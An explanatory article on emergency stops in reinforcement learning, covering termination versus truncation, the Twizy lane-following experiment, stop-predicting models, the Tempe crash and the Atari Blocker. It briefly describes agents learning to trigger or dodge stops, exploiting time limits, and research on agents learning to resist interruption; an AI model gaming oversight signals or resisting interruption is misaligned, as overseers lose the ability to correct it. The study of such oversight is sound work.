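# Manual and automatic emergency stops in reinforcement learning

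## What it means to stop a training episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Errors do little harm in a computer game but can do a lot on a road or beside a factory worker, so people who train agents on physical machines usually keep a way to cut an attempt short. An emergency stop (e-stop) is any mechanism that halts an attempt because something has gone wrong or is about to. It can be manual, where a person watches and presses a button, or automatic, where a computer checks a condition at every step.

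Manual stops take up a person's time, and people's attention lapses. An automatic rule takes very little computation, but it stops some harmless attempts and lets some dangerous ones continue. With either method, the way the learning algorithm records the stop is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the agent learns to avoid a danger or head straight for it.

### A robot that balances a pole

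A cart with a pole hinged on top runs along a short track. Many times a second, the agent reads the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed of both, then pushes the cart left or right. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. In this example, it receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. An episode, or rollout, is one run from a starting position until the run ends for any reason, and a reset puts the cart and pole back afterwards. A reset takes almost no time in a simulator, but on a real robot someone may have to do it by hand.

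The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from there on. If the pole will stay up forever, the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the pole is already toppling and only ten more rewards will come, the value is about 9.6, and this difference trains the agent to correct a lean early.

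Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, presents pole balancing as a task that a designer can set up in two ways. It can be a series of episodes, each ending when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of the track, or it can be one continuing task with a discounted return. In the episodic version, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step, so a fall needs no separate penalty because ending the episode stops the agent from earning more. In the continuing version, a fall doesn't end the task, so the designer has to give it a negative reward.

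### Buttons, fixed limits and learned triggers

A person watching the agent triggers a manual stop. They can react to things nobody planned for, such as a cable catching in the cart's wheel or a colleague reaching across the track. But they have to be there for every episode, and a pole falls so fast that they will often press the button late.

An engineer who knows what failure looks like can instead write a rule that ends the episode when it happens. Pole balancing has had such a rule from the beginning. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, trace it to Widrow and Smith, whose 1964 version of the task ended the episode and reset the apparatus whenever the pole passed a fixed angle. Widrow and Smith's controller learned from a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968, Michie and Chambers made the task a reinforcement learning problem, with a program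 that received only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. Later versions commonly set the angle limit at about 12 degrees. Ainsworth and colleagues note that many popular practice environments contain stop rules, and that even simple ones can shorten training dramatically. The rules help because an agent whose pole is lying flat on the track learns very little about balancing from the rest of that episode.

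A fixed angle limit can cause both kinds of error possible with any stop. If the motor was strong enough to recover a pole at 13 degrees, ending the episode there is a false stop, an interruption when nothing was wrong. If the motor overheats while the pole is upright, the rule does not end the episode, which is a missed stop. The engineer can add limits for temperature and other dangers, but only for dangers that someone has thought of and that a sensor can measure.

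A learned stop rule gets its condition from data. An engineer might record a few hundred episodes, including when a person pressed the stop button, and fit a model that predicts the press. Alternatively, the engineer might record an expert at work and halt the agent when it enters states the expert never visited. Either rule can capture patterns that are hard to write down. It can also fail where data are sparse, and the person who made the recordings may not be there to notice.

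### Ending the episode, blocking an action, taking over

What happens after a trigger varies as much as the triggers do. "Intervention" is a broader term than "stop" and covers any interruption of the agent by a person or an automatic rule.

The simplest intervention ends the episode. The motor cuts out, someone stands the pole up again, and a new run begins. A milder intervention blocks a single action. If the cart is near the end of the track and the agent chooses to push it further, a filter can substitute a push the other way, and the episode continues. In a takeover, a person or another controller acts in the agent's place for a while, steadies the pole, and may then hand control back.

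Ending an episode, blocking an action and taking over control affect the training data differently. When an episode ends early, the algorithm must assign a value to the part that was lost. When an action is blocked, the algorithm must record either the action the agent chose or the one that replaced it. If it pairs the agent's dangerous choice with the harmless outcome of the substitute, the agent gets no signal to stop making that choice. After a takeover, the data includes another controller's actions, which the algorithm can treat as a demonstration or discard.

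Researchers have tried interventions that end the episode, block a single action, or transfer control. In experiments with a self-driving car, a safety driver's intervention ended the episode. In Atari games, a human overseer, and later a program trained on the overseer's decisions, blocked individual actions and let the game continue. Stop rules derived from expert demonstrations end the episode, as does the outside observer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022). When a robot aborts its own trial, the attempt ends and a second policy returns the robot to its starting state. With robot arms, the usual intervention is a takeover. A humanoid robot may fall over if its controller simply stops, so another controller may have to take over before the episode can end safely. For language-model agents, a step limit ends the run, a monitor may block one action or halt everything, and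 a person can shut the system down. Theoretical work on whether agents learn to resist interruption covers both permanent shutdown and temporary overrides.

The word "termination" can mislead in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a high-level policy sets sub-goals for a low-level one. There, a "termination condition" is the point at which a sub-skill finishes and the agent moves on to another. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa et al., 2022) proposes an "emergency action termination", but this only replaces an obsolete sub-goal with a better one, for instance when a drawbridge changes position in front of a ship, and the episode continues.

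### Termination and truncation

When an episode ends, the learning algorithm must account for whether any reward would have followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that many researchers use to connect agents to practice environments. The library reports two separate signals. The first, termination, means that the agent reached a state that ends the episode, usually through success or failure, and the algorithm counts no reward after it. The second, truncation, means that time ran out on an episode that could have continued, so the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two.

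The difference enters through the one-step update, which many algorithms use in some form. After each step the algorithm compares its old estimate of the state's value, v(s), with a target y made from the reward r and the next state s′:

- after a termination, y = r
- after any other step, including a truncated one, y = r + γv(s′)

It then moves the old estimate part of the way to the target, v(s) ← v(s) + α(y − v(s)), where α is a small learning rate. Using its own estimate v(s′) in the target is called bootstrapping.

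Suppose the pole robot is upright and steady in mid-run, in a state with an estimated value of 100, and the episode ends on the next step. If the algorithm records a termination, the target is 1. If it records a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. With α = 0.1, the termination lowers the state's estimate from 100 to 90.1, while the truncation leaves it at 100. The drop then spreads to earlier states, because each state's estimate is computed partly from the estimate for the next state.

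This is correct when the pole falls, because the agent learns that leaning states lead to a loss of 99 and avoids them without anyone having to specify a punishment. It is a mistake when the episode ends because the laboratory is closing, since the pole has not fallen.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is a termination, the best policy may take the last corner at a speed that would wreck the car just after the finish, because nothing after that point counts. If crossing the line is a truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race went on, which is slower but safer. Neither choice is correct in general, so the designer has to specify which task is intended.

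### When every step costs something

Termination can have the opposite effect when rewards are negative. Designers often give an agent a reward of −1 per step so that it will finish quickly. Suppose that the cart now has to carry its pole to a mark on the track under this reward. An untrained agent that never reaches the mark has a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. If it drops the pole and the algorithm records a termination, the target is −1. Dropping the pole is now better by 99 points, so an emergency stop that was meant to discourage falls encourages them.

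A truncation would give −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, the same as carrying on, so the agent would have no incentive either to trigger the stop or to avoid it. Deterring the agent requires a penalty for stopping. Terminating with a penalty p on the final step is worth −1 − p, which is worse than −100 only when p is greater than 99. This threshold rises quickly with the discount factor, from 9 at 0.9 to 999 at 0.999.

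An agent that can already reach the mark needs a smaller penalty to deter it from dropping the pole. Twenty steps at −1 each come to about −18.2 after discounting, while dropping the pole at once yields −1 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 17.2 makes reaching the mark the better choice. But agents do not begin with that skill. Early in training, when continuing still looks like −100, a penalty of 20 makes stopping worth −21, so the agent may learn to drop the pole long before it learns to reach the mark.

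Choosing a reward of −1 per step instead of +1 subtracts 2 from every reward. In a task that never ends, this lowers the value of every policy by the same amount (200 with a discount factor of 0.99), so the best policy stays the best. When episodes can end, a short episode loses less than a long one because it has fewer steps, so the ranking of policies can reverse.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses "survival bias" for the tendency to keep an episode going when rewards are positive, and "termination bias" for the tendency to end it when they are negative. The paper deals with imitation learning in which a second network estimates how closely the agent resembles an expert, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is a function of that score. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, it is negative even for excellent behaviour.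 A score of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1 on every step, so an agent that finds a fast way to end the episode may take it instead of finishing the task.

An algorithm can perform well despite such a bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose it. In both tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the task with negative rewards and badly on the other, so testing it only on the task with negative rewards would not reveal the bias.

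*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) observes that always-positive rewards help when an episode ends in failure, because the agent tries to avoid failing, but do harm when it ends in success, because the agent puts off succeeding. With always-negative rewards, the agent returns to whatever ending it has found, including failures. The paper proposes setting the value after termination deliberately low, regardless of the rewards. This should help with failures, but it seems a poor fit for tasks that are meant to end in success, unless the algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of ending.

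*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* describes avoiding termination and maximising reward as aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer collects more reward. This holds only when continuing the episode adds reward. Ainsworth and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an e-stop that ends the episode with no further reward is already the maximum penalty.

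### When a time limit counts as a failure

The most common stop in training is a time limit, which has nothing to do with danger. Researchers cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps so that the agent starts again and meets a greater variety of situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) examined what happens when an algorithm treats these cut-offs as terminations, which they call a common mistake.

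If the pole robot cannot read the clock, it cannot distinguish an upright pole at step 40 from an upright pole at the time limit. The learning target is bootstrapped at step 40 but is 1 at the limit, so the value estimate settles somewhere between the two. If the robot holds the pole in one steady position throughout and the limit is 100 steps, the episode appears to have a 1-in-100 chance of ending on any step. The robot then estimates the value of that position at about 50 instead of 100. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the estimate is about 91. The error can also grow as the agent improves, because an agent that seldom falls reaches the limit more often. Pardo and colleagues saw this in several simulated robots, where the standard algorithm learned well at first and then levelled off.

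"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes two remedies. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. With this input, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward and fall just before time ran out. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should bootstrap through it, treating it as a truncation. The paper compares the approaches in a small grid world with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer reward, even when it could not get there in time. The agent that received the remaining time stayed put when it had too little time to reach a reward. The bootstrapping agent learned to head for the larger reward from any square, although no training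 episode was long enough to include the whole journey from the far squares.

Bootstrapping had a large effect on the simulated robots. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, Hopper could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, the agents were trained for 50 steps at a time and tested for 1,000, and the bootstrapping agent again did far better than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same correction, particularly for the simulated walkers Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily.

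Pardo and colleagues also studied experience replay, in which the algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again. Earlier work had found that a large store of old steps harms learning in a grid world. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the harm in the same grid world, then almost eliminated it by bootstrapping at the time limit. Their explanation is that the pattern of cut-offs depends on how the agent behaves, so stored cut-offs go out of date as the agent changes. The same should be true of a person's stops. Someone who stopped an early policy at every wobble may let a better policy continue through its wobbles, while the old stops stay in memory.

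Pardo and colleagues advise that algorithms bootstrap after any ending whose cause is not part of the environment, not only after time limits. A tilt limit that stands for a real fall is easy to classify as a termination, because it depends on the state and nothing good would have followed. A manual stop is harder to classify. If the person counts as outside the environment, the advice makes every manual stop a truncation, and the agent learns nothing from it about what alarmed the person. The algorithm must also rely on its estimate for a state just past the point of the stop, where the agent has seldom or never been allowed to continue, and Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions. Recording a termination makes the stop informative, at least while rewards are positive, but the agent then also learns from false stops to avoid places where nothing was wrong.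 Researchers have compared ways of marking human stops by experiment. In the driving case, a safety driver's intervention ended the episode, and the reward was the distance the car had covered by then.

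## Driving: a safety driver ends the episode

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a real car to follow a lane in about 15 minutes. The car had no map and no measurement of its position in the lane. Its only feedback was its speed and the moment a safety driver took over.

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, and the track was a 250-metre stretch of private road. At each step the agent received the car's speed, its steering angle and an image from a single roof camera, then chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The safety driver could intervene by braking, accelerating, turning the wheel, switching off the automation or pressing an emergency stop. Any of these ended the episode, and the driver then steered the car back to the middle of the lane for the next one. These interventions were not takeovers in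 the sense used earlier, because the episode did not continue.

### Distance as the reward

The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so an episode's rewards added up to the distance driven before the safety driver intervened. Kendall and colleagues set no penalty for an intervention, so the agent lost only the reward it would have earned by carrying on, as with the falling pole.

The discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 20 steps away counted for only about an eighth of an immediate one, and the agent was in effect maximising the distance it would cover in the near future. That is probably enough for lane-following, where a steering mistake leads to trouble within seconds, but it would work poorly for tasks where mistakes take longer to show.

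The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two neural networks. One, the actor, is the policy. The other, the critic, estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. After each step the critic moves its estimate towards the target

y = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the actor would choose next, and d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. When the safety driver intervenes, d becomes 1, so the manual stop counts as a termination and the critic learns low values for the situations that come before one.

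This would have been a mistake for stops unrelated to the agent's driving, which usually happened because someone else wanted to use the road. For these cases the system had an "undo" command, which deleted the episode and restored both networks to their state before it began. Undoing is cruder than truncation because it also discards any good driving before the stop, but it doesn't require the critic to estimate what would have happened next.

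The agent added random noise to its steering and speed during training to discover better actions. Kendall and colleagues describe a trade-off between useful noise and the comfort of the safety driver in the car. Large variations expose the agent to more situations, but the driver can more easily anticipate small ones that soon fade.

### Eleven episodes

Kendall and colleagues first tuned the settings in a simulator, where an episode ended when the car left its lane. The simulated car learned to follow the lane within 10 episodes. They found that stopping conservatively, before the car was in serious trouble, led to a better policy, but they give no figures for this.

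The real-road experiments compared two versions of the agent. One learned directly from the camera's pixels. The other used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and approximately rebuild the image from them. After each training episode, the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks, and the driver needed about 10 of those seconds to reposition the car.

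| Agent | Training episodes | Training time | Training distance | Interventions on the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learning from pixels | 35 | 37 min | 298.8 m | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 | 15 min | 195.5 m | 0 |

The better agent covered less than the road's length in training, averaging about 18 metres per episode, and then drove the whole road unaided. The straight-ahead agent's 11 interventions confirm that the road required steering. The figures are each version's best performance, on a single road and at very low speed, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it would.

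### What the driver's judgement supplied

In the simulator, the program had the lane's position and could end the episode by rule. The Twizy had no such measurement. Its safety driver intervened when the car had left its lane and could not recover. Turning that into a condition a computer could check would take a good deal of engineering. The computer would need to find the edge of the lane in an image, then predict from the car's angle and speed whether the car was already correcting itself. It would also have to distinguish bad steering from an approaching car that called for an "undo".

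The one hand-written stop rule ended the episode if the car went faster than 10 km/h. A speed limit makes sense when the reward is speed, because the agent has a reason to accelerate. The rule was easy to automate because the car already measured its own speed.

The agent received the driver's judgement only as a single event, which didn't show what had gone wrong or what the car should have done instead. That event also becomes rarer as the agent improves. At 18 metres per episode, the agent receives about 55 stops per kilometre. An agent that needed help once every 100 km would have to drive for ten hours at the Twizy's top permitted speed to receive one. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that an agent that maximises distance between interventions might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

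Wayve, which ran the experiment, later used more informative data. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that learned to follow routes through city traffic by copying 30 hours of human driving. Wayve lists safety-driver interventions as one of several learning signals and pairs them with the driver's corrective action, which the 2018 agent never used. Wayve argues that a robust driving policy needs both demonstrations and mistakes.

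### A stop that depends on the past

Kendall and colleagues' agent chose its actions from the current image, speed and steering angle. This works if the driver's decision to intervene also depends only on the current situation. But a passenger may put up with one pointless lane change and object to the third, even if the car is in the same position each time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* models stops that depend on what happened earlier in the ride.

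Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The paper's variant, the Termination Markov Decision Process (TerMDP), adds an observer who gives every action in every state a cost. The agent cannot see these costs. At step h, the observer ends the episode with probability

ρ(C − b), where C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h and ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

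C is the total cost so far, and the constant b sets how patient the observer is. The function ρ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C reaches b. Costs can also be negative, so good driving makes up for earlier mistakes.

Suppose that b is 6, the value used in the paper's experiments with programmed costs, and that each needless swerve costs 2. Two cars are in the same lane at the same speed. The first has incurred no costs, and its chance of being stopped on this step is ρ(−6), about 0.2%. The second has swerved twice, and its chance is ρ(−2), about 12%. If both now swerve, the first car's risk rises to 1.8% and the second's to 50%. An agent that sees only the road can't predict these stops, because the road looks the same in both cases.

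The solution is to include the running total C in the agent's state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* proves that the best policy needs no other detail of the car's history.

The stop probability also changes how much the future is worth. An ordinary discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the agent's calculations as a 1% chance that the episode will end after each step. In a TerMDP, the agent can replace that fixed number with its actual chance of surviving the step:

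γ(C) = 1 − ρ(C − b)

The table continues the example. Its last column shows the value of driving on with no further swerves, assuming each step earns a reward of 1, the episode has no time limit and the passenger never forgets.

| Swerves so far | Total cost C | Chance of a stop per step | Discount factor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 404 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.982 | 56 |
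| 2 | 4 | 11.9% | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |

The first swerve barely changes the immediate risk, but it reduces value by nearly 350 points because the slightly higher risk applies to every later step. The third reduces it by only about 6. If the passenger never forgets a swerve, the agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid the first one but very little reason to avoid more after that. The experiments reduce this effect by counting only recent costs, typically those from the last 30 decisions.

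The model also includes false stops. Even a faultless car has a 0.2% chance of being stopped at each step, which adds up to about 7% over 30 steps.

### Learning what the observer dislikes

The agent has to infer the costs from the stops alone, so it searches for the costs that make the observed pattern of stops most likely. Every step on which the observer does not stop the car is also evidence, since it suggests that recent actions were acceptable. The paper proves that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slowest when the chance of a stop is close to 0 or 1, because one more mistake then barely changes that chance.

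The practical version of the method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs. It cuts each episode into short overlapping windows, marks the window that ended in a stop, and trains each network so that its costs, summed over a window, predict whether that window is marked. For each action, the agent then uses the lowest of the three estimates. Where the estimates differ, this can make an action look safer than it is, which encourages the agent to test it. The sum of these lowest estimates becomes an input to the policy and also sets the discount factor.

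The main test was Backseat Driver, a simulated five-lane road on which the agent earned reward for overtaking other cars. In one experiment, the road also contained coins, and each coin the agent collected added 1 to the hidden cost. The agent could see the coins, but it could learn that the passenger disliked them only from the stops.

In a second experiment, five people watched recordings of agents ranging from random to expert and ended the drive when it made them uncomfortable, often because the car kept changing lanes for no apparent reason. The researchers fitted a model to the resulting 512 stops and used it to stop the agent during training. In this report's terms, the model was a learned stop rule. No person had to supervise the training, but the model did not reproduce how a real passenger might get tired or distracted, or change their standards as the driving improved.

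Four further tests used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with programmed costs for behavior such as letting an enemy's bullet pass very close. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* reports them. The ordinary agent ignored why it was being stopped, and the next one also lost a fixed amount of reward at each stop. In the last column, TermPG also received a penalty at every step in proportion to the estimated total cost.

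| Task | Ordinary agent | Fixed penalty per stop | TermPG | TermPG with cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Driving, human data | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

TermPG had a higher average score than the ordinary agent in all six tasks. The evidence is strongest in Breakout and weak in Asterix, where the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. On the human data, TermPG's lead over a fixed penalty is also well within the variation between runs (8.3 ± 1.3 against 7.4 ± 1.7). Adding the cost penalty raised TermPG's score on the human data to 11.8 but sharply lowered it in Breakout, so a designer would have to test whether it helps in a new task.

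The changing discount factor seems to matter a lot. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed 0.99, the average fell in every task, from 8.7 to 6.9 with the coins and from 8.2 to 0.5 in Breakout. Assuming that the observer's memory was half or twice its true length did little harm. An agent with its own memory, which could in principle have computed the running total, did no better than the ordinary agent in most tasks and scored only 3.4 with the coins. TermPG took 67% longer to train than the ordinary method.

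### Helping a person decide when to step in

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes the hidden cost in the 2022 model as a kind of mistrust that builds up as the person watches and eventually leads to an intervention. The paper's own study is from the person's side, with a trained agent that no longer changes. The person can take over for a fixed number of steps, and each takeover has a cost. They may trust the agent too much and let it make mistakes, or trust it too little and keep interrupting it needlessly.

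Menkes and colleagues tried to help people predict the agent instead of modelling trust directly. They built a simulated motorway driver with a deliberate flaw: it drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. A program then chose five recorded episodes to show each participant. It scored each possible selection by training a model on those episodes alone and checking how well the model predicted the agent's actions elsewhere.

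The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring selection, then chose from each pair of paused driving scenes the one in which they would take over. Only five of the ten pairs had a correct answer. People who had seen the high-scoring selection did better on those five (p = 0.02), so a well-chosen preview can reduce both missed and needless interventions. Unlike a safety driver, though, the participants had a paused picture and no time pressure, and they knew that one of the two scenes was supposed to require a takeover. An earlier pilot also found that a preview containing collisions made people associate the agent with collisions, whatever its speed or use of lanes, so a badly chosen preview could produce false stops.

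### Reaction time

Even a person who makes the right decision needs time to carry it out. During a one-second delay, a car moving at 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h) travels 13 metres. At the Twizy's limit of 10 km/h, it travels less than 3 metres, which is one reason a person could serve as the emergency stop in that experiment.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the records of companies that tested self-driving cars on Californian roads in 2014 and 2015. When the system failed and alerted the test driver, the driver took control after 0.83 seconds on average, during which a car moving at 13 metres per second travels about 11 metres. These drivers were trained to do this job and expected to stay alert, and their reaction time was measured from the alert. A safety driver who acts as the emergency stop gets no alert and first has to notice that something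 is wrong.

People who must notice the failure themselves react more slowly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reviews an experiment in which the automation did not react to a braking car ahead. Drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than when driving manually, so at the same speed the car would travel 13 to 20 metres further before braking. Other work in the review found that drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could react about as fast as in manual driving.

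Alerts help only if they come early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average reaction time to a takeover request of about 2.72 seconds, far longer than the Californian figure. In its own road tests, two cars issued the request only about half a second before they left their lane.

Delays in intervening also distort what the agent learns. When the reward is distance, the agent receives more reward for every metre it drives between its mistake and the driver's intervention. It also learns to assign low value first to the last actions before the stop, which may not be the ones that caused the trouble. If the driver misses the danger, the agent receives the full reward for driving through it.

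Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times grew with the number of miles driven autonomously, which they attribute to growing trust. They also found that drivers intervened by choice more often in months when the system failed more often (a correlation of 0.73), which they interpret as a loss of trust. That is plausible, but the data came from only two companies, Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose overall disengagement rates differed by a factor of almost 900. Drivers have more good reasons to intervene in a less reliable car, so the correlation could arise without any change in trust.

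### Vigilance and the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on a road test of an automated driving system, not in a reinforcement learning experiment, but as in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, safety depended on one person who had to watch the car and step in.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicyclist. Each time it changed the label it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would cross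 the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after such a warning, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the operator take over. The car would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, which was no longer possible.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash, so reaction time alone does not explain the missed stop.

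The safety driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. She had already completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and notes that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

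For reinforcement learning, this compounds the problem that Kendall and colleagues identified. As a policy improves, the driver has fewer reasons to intervene, so the agent gets fewer stops to learn from, and the driver becomes more likely to miss the remaining dangers. Fifteen minutes with a car that leaves its lane every 18 metres probably poses little risk of complacency, but a long training run with a nearly competent agent is much more like the situation in Tempe.

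The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety practices. Supervisors rarely checked the videos from the operator-facing camera. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was active, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

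When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on during tests.

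## Atari games: a human overseer trains an automatic blocker

In the driving experiment, a person had to stay in the car for as long as the agent was learning. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to shorten this supervision in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocked its dangerous moves. A program then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training. The program prevented every catastrophe in two games, but in the third the agent found dangerous moves that the program failed to block.

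### From a person to a classifier

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). They define a catastrophe as an action that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. A beginner may drive too slowly, for example, but must never hit a pedestrian.

In the first phase, an untrained agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that the person can keep up. Each step goes as follows:

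1. The agent proposes an action a in the state s.
2. If the action is safe, the overseer lets it through and the agent receives the game's ordinary reward.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward.
4. The system stores s, a and whether the overseer blocked the action.

The episode continues from wherever the safe action leads. The algorithm attaches the penalty to the action that the agent chose, so the agent can learn to stop choosing it.

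In the second phase, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, called the Blocker, on the stored decisions. It learns from examples of both safe and unsafe actions, unlike a stop rule built from expert demonstrations. The Blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. Given the screen and the proposed action, it produces a number between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the action if the number is above a threshold. Failing to block an unsafe action matters far more here than blocking a safe one, so the researchers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. The Blocker then oversees the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours, and it stays in place however good the agent becomes.

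The researchers used simple rules to choose safe actions. In Pong, they always replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, they kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the system always allowed the action that the Blocker rated least dangerous.

### Results in three games

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. All three were "locally avoidable", meaning a person could prevent them at the last moment by changing the agent's action. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

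| Game | Catastrophe | Human labour | Without oversight | With the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | About 4 hours | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | About 4 hours | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | About 4.5 hours | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

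In Pong, the Blocker only had to learn to block "down" when the paddle was just above the zone. Evans reports in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* that it stopped every attempt to enter the zone over ten million frames. It also blocked some safe moves, so the agent scored slightly lower than one that received penalties but was free to enter the zone.

Saunders and colleagues give no error rate for the classifier itself, so missed stops can only be measured by counting catastrophes. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or roughly a hundred times in ten million. A Blocker that missed one attempt in a hundred would still have more than a one-in-three chance of stopping all hundred. A harder test gives more reason for confidence, because the same Blocker also stopped every attempt by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering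 the zone. The Blocker also worked with agents that used different network designs and a different learning algorithm.

In Space Invaders, the difficulty was collecting varied examples. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling enough examples would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

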